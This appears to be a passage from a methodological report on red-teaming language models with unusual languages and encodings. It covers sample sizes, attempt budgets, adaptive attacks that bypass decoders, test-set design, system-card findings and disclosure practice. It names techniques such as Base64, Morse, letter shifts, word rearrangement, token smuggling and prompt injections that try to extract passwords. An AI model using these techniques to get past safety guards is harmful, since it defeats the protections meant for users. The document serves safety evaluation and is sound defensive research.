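The last row shows that a model could refuse all 50 prompts tested in a language and still have a true failure rate of 7%, so 50 refusals are weak evidence that it is safe in that language.

Comparing two languages takes more data. If the true rates are 10% in English and 15% in Swahili, a tester needs nearly 700 separate requests in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Sending the same requests in both languages can reduce this number, because each request is then compared with its own translation.

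Repeating a request is less informative than adding a new one. Suppose a tester collects ten replies to each of ten requests, and replies to the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The hundred replies then provide about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 18 independent ones. Repetition still helps measure how consistent the model is. Vij and colleagues checked a few languages for consistency, then based their results on a single run in each language. They recommend several runs in future.

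The interval accounts only for chance. It doesn't correct for a biased judge, bad translations or a tester who chose the seven easiest requests.

### Repeated attempts and lucky winners

Suppose attack A succeeds on 5% of attempts and attack B on 20%, and attempts are independent. If a tester counts a request as broken when at least one attempt succeeds, the rates are:

| Attempts per request | Attack A | Attack B |
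|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.9% |

A paper that gave attack A 50 attempts and attack B five would report success rates of 92% for A and 67% for B, and would rank the weaker attack first. With equal budgets, B has the higher success rate in every row. The budget should include messages sent during the search as well as those in the final test, and a fair comparison would also match the use of helper models and human time.

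The 92% figure is real in one sense, because an attacker who can try 50 times will usually succeed. Developers should therefore publish how results change with the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for multi-turn attacks, showing how often the model withstands all n attempts as n grows.

When a search tests many strategies on only a few requests each, the best result can greatly overstate that strategy's true success rate. Suppose a search produces 20 encodings, each of which works on 30% of requests, and tests each on ten requests. The chance that a particular encoding works on six or more is about 4.7%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.953²⁰, or about 62%. In that case, the winning encoding has a measured success rate of 60% or more, although it is no better than the others.

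The remedy is to test the winner again on requests that played no part in choosing it. Its expected success rate there is 30%.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks because nobody designed those attacks to beat it. Suppose a provider adds a program that decodes Base64, Morse code and letter shifts before the guard reads a message. On the provider's old list of attacks, the success rate falls from 40% to 2%. A tester who knows about the decoder then runs a new search against the whole system and finds a way of rearranging words that the decoder doesn't cover, which succeeds 35% of the time. The drop to 2% shows that the decoder worked on the known encodings, but 35% is the better estimate of a determined attacker's success rate.

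In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works, can query the complete system and can change the attack in response. The tester runs the same search with the same budget against the system with and without the defence, as Samvelyan and colleagues did before and after fine-tuning Llama 2.

Fixed lists can also exaggerate progress between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the fixed tests in the system card, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to jailbreak its earlier models, and it says it expects those models to score lower. If the cyber tests used the same kind of prompts, part of the gap comes from how OpenAI chose them. The system card's tests reduce this problem in two ways. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training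 data. The multi-turn attackers were also kept out of training, and they could adjust to Astra's replies.

Translating a finished attack into another language is a weak test of robustness in that language. Experts had refined the requests in *ROK-FORTRESS* by trying them repeatedly on Gemini, GPT, Claude and Llama models. On requests without local references, translation into Korean lowered the average risk score by about 10 points across 14 models. Lee and colleagues then removed the jailbreak wording and asked for the same things in a sentence or two. The average gap in compliance between English and Korean was only 0.9 points. However, the five closed models from American companies complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while the five general-purpose open models complied 6.0 points more often. Anyone who ran only the first test would have concluded that the open models were safer in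 Korean. Attackers who refined their prompts in Korean from the start might find a larger weakness than either test showed.

Developers should also keep some languages and encodings out of development. If they repair every failure they find in Swahili, the Swahili score will rise whether or not the model has become safer in other languages. The languages and encodings they hold back should be unlike those they use. For a model trained on Swahili, isiZulu is an easier test than Amharic because it is related to Swahili. If a model has trained on text with each letter shifted three places, rearranging the words tests it on a new encoding, while shifting the letters seven places hardly does.

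A test set drawn from the same material as the training set is a weak test of robustness to long-tail inputs. Zhao and colleagues built 31,000 training examples and 20,000 test examples from the same 17 regional regulatory sources, so a guard trained on the first group has already been trained on the rules behind the second. A held-back language also stops being a fair test once developers have used its results to make fixes. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most multilingual test sets are translations, so a model trained on the English original may have an advantage on all of them. It recommends protecting test sets and replacing them regularly.

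### Translated, adapted and native test sets

Translated test sets are popular because the same request appears in every language, which makes scores comparable. *All Languages Matter* (2023) describes how XSafety, one of the first such sets, was translated with Google Translate and then proofread by professional translators in two rounds, at a cost of $3,000. A check of 10% of the results found over 99% acceptable. But the paper acknowledges that a correct translation may still not represent harm in the other culture. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) likewise notes that translated sets inherit the kinds of harm in their English source.

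For example, one request in the government exercise was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese version under Canadian law. The copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless.

Ning and colleagues' set of 45,000 entries in 12 languages combines translations, translations adapted to local culture, and text written by native speakers. Their procedure translates an English item, has a language model score the result against the purpose of the test, and revises it if the score is too low. People then review it. After these steps, the share of sampled items with errors fell from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. The 71% seems to reflect a strict standard, since native speakers who checked MultiJail translations for Zhang and colleagues found notable problems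 in only 11%.

English had the lowest vulnerability score for only four of the nine models in *LinguaSafe*. Hungarian, a medium-resource language, had the highest score for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the native items differ between languages, so the Hungarian ones may have been harder. The score also averages the safety of a model's replies with its ability to recognise harmful text in multiple-choice questions, so it is not an attack success rate.

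The native items may also be biased because Ning and colleagues selected harmful text from websites and other sources partly with guard classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. Harmful Bengali or Malay text that these guards couldn't recognise may have been left out, even though a test of unfamiliar input needs exactly that text. Bengali and Malay are the only languages in the benchmark that Ning and colleagues classify as low-resource.

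*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) avoids that filter by using requests written directly in Albanian. The set has 2,951 requests in 11 categories, phrased as an ordinary user might type them and averaging 8.7 tokens. It covers only standard written Albanian, leaving out slang and the Gheg and Tosk dialects, so it may underestimate the risks for many speakers. The English translations come from Google Translate and were not systematically corrected, so a tester would need to correct them before comparing Albanian with English. The suggested scoring labels replies only as safe or unsafe, so the tester would also need to add a category for replies that misunderstand the request.

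*ROK-FORTRESS* separates the effect of the language from that of the local setting. Each of its 670 culture-specific requests has four versions. A harmless equivalent would be a question about the opening hours of the New York Public Library and the same question about the National Library of Korea, each asked in English and in Korean. A translated set contains only the two versions about the New York library, so its Korean users ask about American institutions.

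Changing the setting from the United States to Korea lowered the risk score by about 4 points on average, less than half the effect of changing the language. In English, the score fell for all 14 models. Lee and colleagues cite two other Korean studies, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, which found instead that culturally adapted requests succeeded more often. They point out that KSAFE-MM used images and newly written requests about sensitive Korean topics, while their own study mostly replaced American names and places with Korean ones. "Culturally adapted" can therefore describe either method, but swapping names won't reveal a harm that has no American equivalent. Korean is a well-resourced language, so these results may not apply to Hausa or Khmer.

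| Test set | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | Comparing one model across languages | Mistranslations, and harms chosen from an English point of view |
| Culturally adapted | Separating language from local setting | Needs experts, who must decide what counts as equivalent |
| Natively written | Finding local harms and ordinary phrasing | Scores in different languages are not directly comparable |

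A developer that can afford only one new test set for an untested language should probably start with native requests and harmless controls, because these can reveal problems it didn't know to look for. A small translated set would then show whether the model does worse in that language than in English.

### What developers and governments report

Recent system cards only partly address robustness to long-tail inputs. The jailbreak section of the GPT-6 Astra card covers biological, violent and cyber risks, with 95% intervals for the fixed tests, but it doesn't describe any breakdown by language or encoding. OpenAI also ran these tests on the model without its production classifiers, so they measure only one layer of the product.

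In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that the quality of the model's output varies by language, and lists two multilingual tests, GMMLU and MILU, under capabilities. The card's rates for single harmful requests come from seven widely spoken languages. A model's capability in a language helps to interpret its safety there, since a more capable model will misunderstand fewer harmful requests, but capability is not a measure of safety.

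Some outside testing covers more languages. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) includes an assessment in 18 languages. Most benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

The main government evidence comes from Vij and colleagues, who tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but they don't identify which model got which result. Every language was within about 10 to 15% of English, and English did worse than other languages on privacy. Jailbreak prompts had the lowest share of acceptable replies, with only about half acceptable for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

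That last figure is easy to misread as a 50% attack success rate. The category came from a set of 251 prompt injections, which try to make a model ignore earlier instructions or reveal a password. A reply can fail the test without giving dangerous information. The testers also put the system instructions and the user's text into a single message, which made it harder for the models to tell them apart. The headline figures combine all 16 techniques in the set, including token smuggling, which disguises words to get them past a filter.

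The government exercise is also old by the field's standards. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published a web page about it, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, in February 2025. In February 2026, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised the need for tests in under-represented languages. Neither these system-card tests nor the government exercise measures how often a current product, with its guards switched on, gives harmful help in a language such as Hausa or a code such as Morse. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the classifiers or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

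### What to report and what to withhold

The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, type of harm, method of attack and disagreement between raters, instead of as a single score. Together with the sampling and comparison problems described here, this suggests a minimum list for any report on unusual inputs:

- the exact model and date, the system prompt, and which guards were on
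- each language, script and type of encoding, with the number of separate requests
- who wrote or translated the requests, and what share native speakers checked
- counts of harmful help, refusals, misunderstandings and useless replies
- the judge's detection and false alarm rates in each language, and how often human raters disagreed
- refusal rates on matched harmless requests
- success after one attempt and after larger budgets, including messages spent on the search, with intervals
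- whether the attacker could adapt to the defence, and which languages and encodings the developers had never used

Testers can do all of this without publishing a working attack. They can send the prompts and replies privately to the developer, agree on a publication date, and then publish the method, totals and harmless examples of each encoding. To prove later that the results came from a particular test set, they can publish its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Independent researchers can apply to see the full set under an agreement.

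Researchers differ in how they share their data. Zaghouani and colleagues share theirs on request. Lee and colleagues published 791 of their 1,235 tasks in full, including the harmful prompts, which makes their work easier to repeat but also lets attackers use the prompts and developers train on them. Multilingual material can leak in more ways, because translators, annotation companies and online translation services all handle it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that many of them have not been vetted to handle such material, and that export controls may limit who can read the most technical items.

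Even totals can help an attacker, since a table of results by language shows which language to try first. Withholding the table for long would achieve little, because an attacker with a translation program can try 20 languages in an afternoon. It makes more sense to give the developer a few weeks to fix the worst cases and then publish the table, so that speakers of each language can see how well the model protects them.
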